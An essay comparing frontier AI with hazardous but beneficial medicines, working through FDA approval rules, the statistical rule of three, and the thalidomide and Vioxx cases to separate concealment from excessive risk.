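# Hazardous but valuable drugs and vaccines as precedents for frontier AI

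## Why compare frontier AI with drugs and vaccines?

Some medicines do a lot of good but injure or kill a small share of the people who take them. Over the past century, governments, courts and drug companies have worked out rules on what makers must test before selling such products, who pays for injuries, and when to stop sales. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, invites comparison with these medicines because the companies that build it say it may bring both great benefit and catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe frontier AI systems as usually general in purpose, expensive to develop, open to misuse because the same abilities serve good and bad ends, and risky for society as well as the individual user.

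Tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol are the more common precedents for a dangerous industry. Cigarette makers spent decades publicly disputing health risks that their own scientists took seriously in private. Asbestos firms did not disclose lung disease among their workers, and the companies behind leaded petrol assured the public that an additive they knew to be poisonous was safe. Once the harms became public, there were few benefits to weigh against them, because people could do without most of what these products offered or get it elsewhere. Smoking gives some pleasure, asbestos resists fire but so do other materials, and refiners had other ways to stop engines from knocking.

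AI companies differ from these on both counts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written a long essay on AI's upsides, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and another on its dangers, which the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats as a follow-up to the first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the second essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Staff have been blunter about the dangers. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent,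 though he called the risk from current models low. Both companies must also describe their risks to investors before they sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) suggested that these might include existential risks.

A company that promises cures and economic growth while warning of disaster looks more like the maker of a strong drug than a cigarette maker. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, also compared AI to drugs. He wanted new models vetted before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Just Security noted that the order that followed ruled out that idea.

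The likeness is only partial. A drug maker has to demonstrate a drug's benefit before selling it, whereas much of the benefit that AI companies describe is still in the future. The risk of taking a drug also falls mostly on the patient, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never used AI.

### What "safe" means for a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and products that emit radiation. The AI Now Institute traces the agency's powers over drugs to scandals. A 1906 law dealt mainly with labels. In the 1930s, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people, many of them children. In 1938, Congress barred companies from marketing a drug without first applying to the FDA with proof that it was safe. The FDA's remit expanded in 1962 to include proof that a drug works.

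The result is what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. They stress that the testing and the veto belong together. The regulator's standard is likely to be higher than the company's own, so the company has a reason to test more than it otherwise would. It also has a reason to behave well, since its future profits depend on the next drug it brings to the same regulator.

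The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, explains that because all drugs can have adverse effects, showing that a drug is safe has to mean showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. This comparison, called the benefit-risk balance, weighs expected good against expected harm for a stated group of people, relative to the best available alternative. There is no formula for it. FDA reviewers consider the disease and its existing treatments, the evidence, the remaining uncertainty, and what they can do to manage the risk, such as printing a warning or limiting the approved use to the patients who gain most.

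A side effect that is tolerable in one drug can disqualify another. A risk of fatal infection may be acceptable in a drug for a cancer that nothing else treats, but not in one for a mild rash that clears up by itself. The FDA also expects to tolerate less risk in preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy, so vaccines face a strict standard. The agency judges a drug for the whole intended population, so it can refuse one that some informed patients would have chosen to take. It sometimes counts harm to other people as well. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them, and for infectious disease medicines, it considers transmission.

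The balance between a drug's benefits and risks can shift after approval. On the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, Jim Smith, an official at the agency, gave the example of natalizumab (Tysabri), a treatment for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it after successful trials, but a few months later two patients developed a life-threatening brain infection that the trials had not revealed. The company withdrew the drug and suspended all its trials. After a public meeting with experts, patients and their families, the FDA concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. It allowed the drug back on the market on condition that doctors check patients regularly and the company study the infection further. The risk of infection remained, but patients now knew about it and could weigh it against a disabling disease.

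Some products cause harm even when they are properly made and properly used. The risk of such harm is called residual risk, and the law has two main ways of dealing with it. Suppose a well-tested, honestly labelled vaccine still causes a severe reaction in one person in 100,000. Under negligence, the injured person has to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, and she would probably lose. Under strict liability, the maker can be held responsible for the harm even if it was careful. American courts widely adopted strict liability for products after a 1963 California decision, but they still generally require the injured person to show that the product was defective. A vaccine with a rare, unavoidable side effect may not count as defective.

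### How a drug reaches the public

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies, then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. The agency has 30 days to review the request and can block the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Human testing normally has three phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
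|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps a specific population; catch less common harms | About 25–30% |

Multiply the last column and only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 come out of Phase 3.

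For a long time, the FDA usually required two rigorous trials for approval. In February 2026, two of its leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one would be the default. The agency had been legally able to accept a single trial plus confirming evidence since 1997, so the announcement changed what companies can expect. AP reported that the aim was to speed up access. But a company that runs one large trial instead of two will, other things being equal, have given the drug to fewer people before it goes on sale.

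Drug trials are poor at finding rare harms. They are small and short, and they enrol a narrow range of patients, according to FDA training slides. Once a drug is on the market, people take it for years, alongside other drugs, and with illnesses that would have kept them out of the trial. Post-market surveillance is the search for harms at this stage. The FDA's *Step 5*, a guide to that work, describes two methods. Through MedWatch, doctors, patients and companies report problems they notice. These reports depend on somebody suspecting the drug, so the FDA also uses the Sentinel Initiative to search health records and insurance claims for problems.

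Safety problems found after approval seldom lead to a ban. In one study of such problems, summarised by the advocacy group Alliance for Patient Access, the FDA's responses included three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications to doctors and patients.

### The rule of three

A trial can miss a rare harm. As a rule of thumb, if none of the *n* people in a trial suffers the harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

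The derivation in Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, takes a few lines. Call the true risk per person *p*. The chance that one person escapes harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* people escape, if their outcomes are independent, is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. So look for the highest risk at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

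(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For groups of more than about 30 people, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Even with 20 people, the shortcut gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

The same rule also gives the trial size needed for a given level of reassurance. To rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a company needs a trial of about 30,000 people with no cases. The largest Phase 3 trial in the table above, with 3,000 people, can rule out only harms more common than 1 in 1,000.

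Real products often fall well short even of that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. For medicines against common diseases, the median was 1,787 people, so a harm affecting about 1 in 600 could go unseen. If ten million people then took such a drug, a harm at that rate would affect more than 16,000 of them. For medicines against rare diseases, the median was 333 people, so a harm affecting about 1 in 110 could go unseen. For vaccines, the median was 9,772 people, which lowers that rate to about 1 in 3,300. The yearly median was about 1,900 people in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

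The 3/*n* figure is the highest rate consistent with a record of no harm, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The resulting figures ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They differed because the series had different numbers of patients, so they can't be used to tell which surgeons were more dangerous. The rule suits harms that are easy to attribute to a drug. Some patients would have heart attacks without the drug, so researchers testing whether it causes them have to detect an excess over the normal number, which can take many more people.

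The assumption that applies least well to AI is that each person's outcome is independent of everyone else's. Thirty thousand patients have separate bodies, but a single flaw in an AI model can reach thirty thousand users at once because they share the same software. Drug regulators also have a fair idea of which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give liver damage as an example of a harm with established measurements and statistics. They doubt that AI offers anything comparable, because for some of its possible harms nobody can yet list the outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities.

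### Two questions for every case

When people call the sale of a product wrong, they may mean that the company lied, that the product's benefits didn't justify its risks, or something else, and they tend to raise these objections together. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the sale would still seem wrong if the company had told everyone all it knew (the disclosure test), and whether it would still seem wrong if the benefit had been much larger.

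If cigarette companies had published everything they knew from the start, nobody could accuse them of deceit. We would still judge that smoking does far more harm than good, because smokers still die even though packets now carry blunt warnings. But if cigarettes also prevented dementia, doctors would argue about who should smoke and how much, as they do with any strong medicine. Our judgement of cigarettes themselves therefore depends on how little benefit they offer.

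Leaded petrol is a harder case. Candour from the companies would not have helped a child who lived beside a busy road, because she could not avoid breathing the fumes. A larger benefit to drivers would not obviously have justified poisoning her either. This objection concerns third-party risk, the risk to people who neither use a product nor agreed to it, and it can still apply when companies are candid and the benefit to users is large.

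How much a drug case can tell us about AI depends on why we object to what the company did. If we object only because it hid the risks, the case is a warning to AI companies that hide what they know, but is much less relevant to one that publishes its fears. If our judgment depends on the size of the drug's benefit, then the cures promised from AI matter, and so does the quality of the evidence for that promise. An objection that depends on neither applies to an AI company however open it is and however useful its product.

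Neither question is simple. Disclosure affects the harm as well as the blame, since doctors who know of a danger prescribe the drug to fewer people. A company can also disclose a lot about risk while withholding some information. Anthropic publishes a report of more than 100 pages on whether its systems pose catastrophic risk, and the table of contents lists a redacted appendix. There may be good security reasons for the redaction, but outsiders can't check them. A company that did too little testing to learn of a danger could publish every document it has and still leave its customers uninformed. The complaint against it would be negligence rather than concealment.

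## Was thalidomide condemned for what was hidden or for what was never tested?

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects, mostly shortened or missing arms and legs, in up to 10,000 children in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Critics of its maker, the West German company Chemie Grünenthal, say that it hid the nerve damage the drug caused in adults, that it never tested whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and that no sleeping pill could be worth such harm. The evidence of concealment is strong for the nerve damage but weak for the birth defects. People often merge these charges into one story, in which the company knew its pill deformed babies and kept quiet.

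### A pill that seemed impossible to overdose on

Grünenthal began selling thalidomide on 1 October 1957 under the name Contergan. A pack of 30 tablets cost 3.90 marks and needed no prescription. *Contergan*, a collection of essays by historians (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017), reports that about five million West Germans took it. From spring 1960 it was the country's most popular sleeping pill, and among all medicines only aspirin sold more. Some cough and pain remedies also contained thalidomide, so people could take it without wanting a sedative.

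Thalidomide's main selling point was safety. An overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill, but one person who swallowed 144 tablets of Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, in a suicide attempt recovered without lasting harm. Grünenthal advertised the drug as non-toxic and, in one slogan quoted by the German broadcaster DW, "as harmless as a sugar cookie". The scientific review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* says that doctors also received free sample packets to give to patients with morning sickness.

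West Germany had no general drug law in 1957. Manufacturers decided for themselves how to test a new medicine, and nothing required them to look for harm to an unborn child.

### The nerve damage

Grünenthal received scattered reports of side effects in 1958 and 1959, and many more in 1960 and 1961. Some people who took the drug for months developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of several nerves that can cause painful tingling in the hands and feet. Doctors who noticed such harm usually wrote only to the manufacturer. Anne Crumbach, in the collection edited by Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, argues that this gave the company a near-monopoly on the evidence and let it delay the news. By Grünenthal's figures, the number of people taking the drug each day rose from 350,000 at the end of 1959 to about a million in autumn 1961. The company did not list the side effects in its instructions for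 users until 1961. That May, it applied to make the drug prescription-only, and the first German articles on the nerve damage appeared.

Prosecutors later accused Grünenthal staff of lying to doctors who questioned them, trying to suppress the reports, and paying other doctors to write favourable ones, according to the Sydney Morning Herald. The defendants denied all this and said they had acted promptly.

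The court in Aachen convicted nobody, but its order closing the case in December 1970 addressed the nerve damage. *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the order at length. The judges did not blame Grünenthal for missing the nerve damage before launch, because even conscientious testing might not have revealed it. They blamed the company for telling doctors and users too little, too late, once the drug was on sale. They reasoned that anyone who sells a drug creates a source of danger, and that users who have not heard of the danger cannot protect themselves. In their view, the maker should therefore bear the risk while scientists are still unsure whether the drug is at fault, and even a slight suspicion will generally oblige it to act.

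That standard would be demanding for AI companies too, since they are often the first to learn that one of their models has misbehaved.

### The birth defects

In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to a rise in babies born with malformed limbs. A German newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently suspected the drug, and The Lancet published his letter in December.

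The link between thalidomide and birth defects took four years to emerge, partly because the drug harmed the embryo at doses that did little to the mother except make her drowsy. The embryo was vulnerable from about 35 to 50 days after the woman's last period, and a single tablet in that time could be enough to harm it. Margit Hudelmaier, who chairs the German victims' association, said that her mother took only one tablet and had forgotten it until her son reminded her.

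Roughly half of the affected children were West German, about one for every thousand people who took the drug there. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 3,000 ordinary users to have a good chance of including even one such birth. A single case would not have proved much, because similar defects also occur without thalidomide.

Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that a Grünenthal employee took samples of thalidomide home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug went on sale. This doesn't show that anyone at the company linked the drug to the defect, though it looks damning in hindsight. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who spent six weeks investigating in Germany, was struck that some of the affected children had parents who worked for the drug companies. Those parents, at least, presumably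 didn't know that the drug could cause birth defects.

### Frances Kelsey and the American "investigation"

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company, part of Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first assignment. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could begin selling the drug.

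In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that she and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found problems with Merrell's application. Merrell had sent in about thirty doctors' reports, and many read more like testimonials than studies. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and told it so again after it resubmitted. The company had five tons of the drug in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018), and wanted to sell it in time for Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

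Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter, but he spoke to her by phone several times without mentioning it until she asked. In May she wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known of the problem and had not disclosed it forthrightly. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent in not disclosing it but, as Kelsey remembered it, could not establish anything.

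Because a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, Kelsey asked what it might do to a foetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied it only in late pregnancy, long after the limbs have formed. The company was unwilling to run another study but offered to print a warning. That September it brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where some of them accused the agency of obstruction. Kelsey remembered that the criticism ended when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data to answer.

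Kelsey had not foreseen missing limbs. She described her objections as theoretical, resting mostly on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats a former colleague's claim that she had mislaid part of the application and kept asking for more information to hide the loss. That claim is second-hand, and it does not explain why two other reviewers also found faults. Cato's argument that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide in the end is harder to dismiss, since Merrell had already agreed to a pregnancy warning. The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company, and while Merrell was trying to meet it, evidence of the danger came from families in other countries.

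Even so, thalidomide reached American patients. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called an investigation, and told many of them that the drug would soon go on sale and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug. After the news from Germany, Merrell at first warned only the thirty or forty investigators named in its application, and wrote to the rest months later. The FDA traced 17 affected children in the United States. About ten of their mothers had taken tablets from the trial, and the others had got the drug abroad. The scandal helped push a stricter drug law through Congress in 1962.

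The trial might have exposed the danger sooner. A German researcher, H. Weicker, asked American medical centres whether they had seen more of these deformities, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. But Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, and a letter from the German company also gave that impression. He therefore reasoned that if the drug were to blame, there would be cases all over the country. AI companies also give early versions of their models to selected users and call it testing. How much they learn depends on whether anyone records who used which version and what happened.

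### Would better tests have found the defect?

Grünenthal maintains that it could not have known thalidomide was dangerous to unborn children. Harald Stock, then its chief executive, said in 2012 that the company had followed the science and industry standards of the time. BioEdge quotes him as regretting that the danger "could not be detected by the tests that we and others carried out". This claim has some support. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that routine tests on rodents showed no toxicity, so researchers did not anticipate the birth defects. The Cato Institute cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 law. In their view, laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and the harm was rare enough for a normal-sized set of trials to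 miss.

By 1960 doctors had good reason to worry about drugs in pregnancy. Kelsey recalled that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls, and that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies. She had worked on quinine and embryos years earlier. After thalidomide was withdrawn, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at its British distributor, gave it to pregnant rabbits and produced malformed young. An animal test could therefore have revealed the danger, though a company that tested only rats or mice might well have missed it.

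The complaint is about tests that companies did not run, which Stock's defence does not address. Even without the right test animal, Grünenthal could have looked for harm once Contergan was on sale by asking doctors to record what happened to patients who took it while pregnant. Kelsey asked Merrell for case histories of this kind. Murray, relying on others to notice any problem, replied that with so many people using the drug, one would already have come to light.

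The drug's promotion makes this failure worse. According to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*, the impression that pregnant women could take it safely was created deliberately. A company that encourages a use has a stronger duty to check that it is safe than one that advises against it.

### Was a safer sleeping pill worth having?

In April 1961 Merrell argued that thalidomide should be approved because, unlike barbiturates, it could not be used for suicide. Kelsey saw "a grain of truth" in this, because many people who take an overdose hope to be found in time. But she did not think this advantage outweighed the danger, or how much about the drug was still unknown.

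Whether thalidomide's benefit justified its risk depends on who took it. For a man with insomnia who might otherwise have taken barbiturates, it could have been the better choice, provided his doctor watched for nerve damage. For a pregnant woman, the benefit was a night's sleep or relief from nausea, which came nowhere near justifying the risk. The child had no say and bore most of the harm. Kelsey said that giving a drug to a pregnant woman exposes two people to it, so thalidomide put a third party at risk as well as being a poor choice for the patient. The third charge is therefore right about pregnancy but too broad for the drug as a whole, which doctors now use under strict controls to treat a blood cancer.

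### The trial and the apology

Prosecutors charged nine Grünenthal directors and technicians in March 1967, in a 952-page indictment that named 378 witnesses, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Makers Of Thalidomide To Face Trial In May*. Seven were on trial when proceedings opened in May 1968, according to the photo agency picture alliance. The charges included negligent homicide and both negligent and wilful bodily harm. The trial became a contest between experts, and the defence disputed that thalidomide had caused the deformities.

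The court stopped the criminal case on 18 December 1970, after Grünenthal had reached a settlement with the victims. According to the German weekly Jungle World, the stated grounds were the defendants' slight guilt and a lack of public interest. A law passed the following year set up a foundation to pay the victims and ended their claims against the company. The criminal case closed without a verdict on whether Grünenthal should have discovered the danger to unborn children.

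Chemistry World's *Fifty years after the event Grünenthal issues an apology* reports that in 2012, at the unveiling of a memorial in Stolberg, the company's home town, Stock expressed "sincere regrets about the consequences of thalidomide" and asked victims to see the company's long silence as a sign of shock. Germany's ombudsman for disabled people told DW that Grünenthal was finally admitting its wrongdoing. Nick Dobrik of the UK's Thalidomide Trust disagreed. In RAPS's *After 50 Years, Victims Finally Receive Apology*, he said that a genuine apology would admit wrongdoing and this one had not. Stock's words support Dobrik's view, since he apologised for the silence but still defended the testing. Grünenthal's *Our Responsibility Today* says that Michael Wirtz, a shareholder, made another public apology in 2021 on behalf of his family.

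### If Grünenthal had told everyone what it knew

If Grünenthal had published the reports of nerve damage as they came in, patients could have decided whether to keep taking the pills, and many could have stopped before the damage became severe. The company is therefore condemned for the nerve damage mainly because it concealed those reports.

Candour would have done less to prevent the birth defects, because there is no good evidence that the company knew of them before late 1961. Still, if the company had disclosed in the leaflet that nobody had tested the drug in early pregnancy, some women would have avoided it. Earlier news of the nerve damage would have cut sales and might have led other people to ask Kelsey's question. But a warning to pregnant women would have missed those who did not yet know they were pregnant, because the drug could cause birth defects from only about five weeks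 after a woman's last period.

The main complaint about the birth defects would therefore stand even if Grünenthal had disclosed everything it knew. The company sold the drug for four years without seriously trying to find out what it did in pregnancy, when it could have started by asking doctors to keep records. A more valuable drug might have justified more risk, but it would not have excused skipping such an easy check.

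## Was Vioxx wrong because Merck hid its risks or because the risks were too great?

Unlike Grünenthal, the American company Merck tested its drug on thousands of people. Vioxx, the brand name of rofecoxib, was an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when one of its own trials showed that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clots. More than 80 million people had taken it. Merck had published the first sign of this risk in 2000, so it did not hide the heart attacks outright, but it trained its sales staff to steer doctors away from the subject. It is less clear whether the drug should have been on sale at all. Experts who had seen the evidence disagreed, and two panels voted to let Vioxx return.

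### A painkiller that spares the stomach

Common anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cited an estimate that each year these drugs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500.

The drugs work by blocking two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 is active all the time and helps maintain the stomach lining and lets blood platelets clump together. COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue, where it produces the substances that cause pain and swelling. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and leaves COX-1 largely alone, so it relieves pain with less damage to the stomach.

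The same selectivity may promote clots. COX-1 helps make thromboxane, which narrows blood vessels and makes platelets stick together. COX-2 is the body's main source of prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. A drug that blocks only COX-2 lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so it could make clotting more likely.

Two FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), later doubted that this theory fully explained the extra risk. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, they pointed out that in several large trials, COX-2 drugs had caused no more heart trouble than the older painkillers ibuprofen or diclofenac. If the theory were right, adding low-dose aspirin, which blocks COX-1, should have removed the extra risk, but it had not.

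### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx (rofecoxib) was easier on the stomach than naproxen. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis one of the two drugs. The Vioxx dose was 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Bombardier and colleagues followed the patients for a median of nine months and found that the two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. For every 100 patients treated for a year, there were 2.1 confirmed stomach events, such as ulcers and bleeding, on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen. The rates of the most dangerous events, such as perforations and severe bleeding, were 0.6 and 1.4.

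But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen patients. The paper attributed the difference to naproxen preventing heart attacks, much as aspirin does. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, objects to how the paper presented the numbers. It gave the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. Readers therefore saw an 80% reduction on naproxen instead of a four- or fivefold increase on rofecoxib.

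The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible. Merck had little other evidence. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist and co-author of the paper, looked for studies of whether such painkillers protect the heart and found only one, which was about a different drug, flurbiprofen.

The paper also left out three heart attacks. In 2005, during litigation over Vioxx, a Merck memo emerged showing that at least two of its authors had known months before publication that 20 patients taking Vioxx, not 17, had suffered heart attacks. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported that including the three cases raises the relative risk of heart attack from 4.25 to 5.0.

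Even three extra cases weaken the naproxen theory. Berman reports that trials suggest aspirin cuts heart attacks by about 30%. If naproxen did the same and rofecoxib were harmless, patients on rofecoxib would have 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. With the published count, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 1.4 to 17.4, so it just included 1.4. With the three extra cases it ran from 1.7 to 20.1, so an effect the size of aspirin's no longer easily explained the gap.

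### What Merck told doctors

Merck announced the VIGOR results in March 2000, presented its research at medical meetings and gave the FDA the detailed heart data. Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat at a congressional hearing in May 2005, gave the company credit for publishing. But he objected to what Merck's 3,000 sales representatives said to doctors, according to the hearing record, *Risk and Responsibility* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2005). His staff had gone through more than 20,000 pages of documents.

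When doctors asked about the heart attacks, Merck's representatives showed them a "cardiovascular card". It pooled figures from other studies and listed a cardiovascular death rate of 0.1 for Vioxx and 0.8 for other anti-inflammatory drugs. Merck gave the representatives a script for saying that the rate on Vioxx was eight times lower. An FDA official told the committee's staff that those studies were irrelevant to the drug's heart safety and that using them this way was "ridiculous".

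In February 2001 an FDA advisory panel concluded that doctors should be told about the heart findings. The next day Merck sent its sales representatives a bulletin that told them "Do not initiate discussions" about the panel or the VIGOR trial. It sent a similar one in May after a critical article in the New York Times. When a medical journal published another warning that summer, Merck launched "Project Offense", which taught representatives to deal quickly with doctors' worries and return to the main sales message. The FDA did not get a discussion of heart risk onto the label until April 2002, two years after the VIGOR announcement, and doctors had been prescribing Vioxx throughout that time.

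Berman quotes emails from some of Merck's scientists. In 1997 Briggs Morrison warned that barring patients in a trial from taking aspirin would lead to more clots, which could "kill [the] drug". Reicin suggested leaving out people at high risk of heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of research, wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and blamed the way the drug worked. In January 2001 he told the chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen explained the whole difference. Merck also discussed a trial to measure the heart risk, but worried that it would send the "wrong signal" about its confidence in Vioxx.

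These emails do not prove that Merck knew its drug caused heart attacks. In his message of January 2001, Scolnick allowed that naproxen might explain part of the gap. But he plainly thought the question was still open, though Merck's press office and sales force presented it as settled. An AI company could do something similar by publishing a frank risk report while its sales staff reassured customers.

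Another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, enlisted doctors in what they thought was research. Berman describes it as an exercise by the marketing division to get them to prescribe Vioxx. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, the published results omitted the deaths of some participants. The ADVANTAGE paper's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft before sending it to him.

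### Merck's defence

Merck said it left out the three heart attacks because they happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance, and that they did not materially change the paper's conclusions. The editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published VIGOR, disagreed. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) warned readers that inaccurate data cast doubt on some of the article's conclusions. Gregory Curfman said one of these was the claim that only patients already at high risk had been in danger. He also said a Merck editor had deleted heart data from the manuscript two days before submission, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

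The journal's editors added in 2006 that the trial's cut-off date for counting heart attacks was a month earlier than the one for stomach events. Fixing a cut-off date in advance normally protects against picking favourable data, but these dates left more time to record the drug's benefit to the stomach than its harm to the heart.

The journal is also partly to blame. Berman writes that its editors learned of the three cases in 2001, more than four years before they published their concern, and that the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck. The paper reported heart attacks only as percentages, and the reviewers could have asked for the number.

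In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) replied for Merck that any suggestion of impropriety was "simply false" and that its marketing had given balanced and accurate information. Merck's board hired a former federal judge, John Martin, to investigate. In his 2006 report, he concluded that executives had acted with integrity and had sincerely believed the naproxen theory. Merck's funding alone doesn't make the report wrong, and the theory had outside support. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the 2001 panel who later became a prominent critic of Vioxx, said at the time that the data suggested naproxen gave at least some protection.

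Even if Merck sincerely believed that naproxen protected the heart, that belief is a poor defence of the cardiovascular card. Merck could have told doctors that VIGOR, the only large trial to compare Vioxx with naproxen, had found more heart attacks on Vioxx, and then explained its theory. Instead, it used unrelated studies in the card to suggest that Vioxx was much safer than drugs like naproxen.

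### The trial that ended sales

The evidence that settled the matter came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib had a new use in preventing growths in the bowel. It compared 25 mg a day with a placebo in 2,586 people whose earlier growths had been removed, and its plan included monitoring their hearts. Because the control group took a placebo, nobody could attribute the result to naproxen.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed clots in 46 patients on rofecoxib (Vioxx) and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Most of the difference came from heart attacks and strokes, and ten people died in each group. The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day.

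The two groups had similar numbers of clots in the first 18 months, 22 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, but these were too few to show that short courses were safe. The confidence interval for those months allowed for as many as 9 extra events per 1,000 patient-years. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, used records from California's public insurance programme for people on low incomes and found a higher risk within the first 30 days, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The patients in those records were less healthy than those in the trials. They also weren't assigned their drugs at random, so those who took rofecoxib may have differed from the rest in other ways.

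Graham and his colleagues also made the best-known estimate of the total harm. They combined the extra risk seen in trials with the number of American prescriptions and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Waxman quoted the top of that range at the hearing, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes a lower maximum of 120,000 to the same group.

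*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a much larger figure of 1.3 million potential extra events worldwide, calculated by multiplying the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by 80 million users. That is probably far too high, because the APPROVe patients took rofecoxib daily for an average of 2.4 years, whereas many ordinary users took it briefly for period pain or an injury.

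All these numbers are estimates, because nobody can tell which patients would have had a heart attack without Vioxx. For the same reason, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that voluntary reports from doctors could not have revealed the danger.

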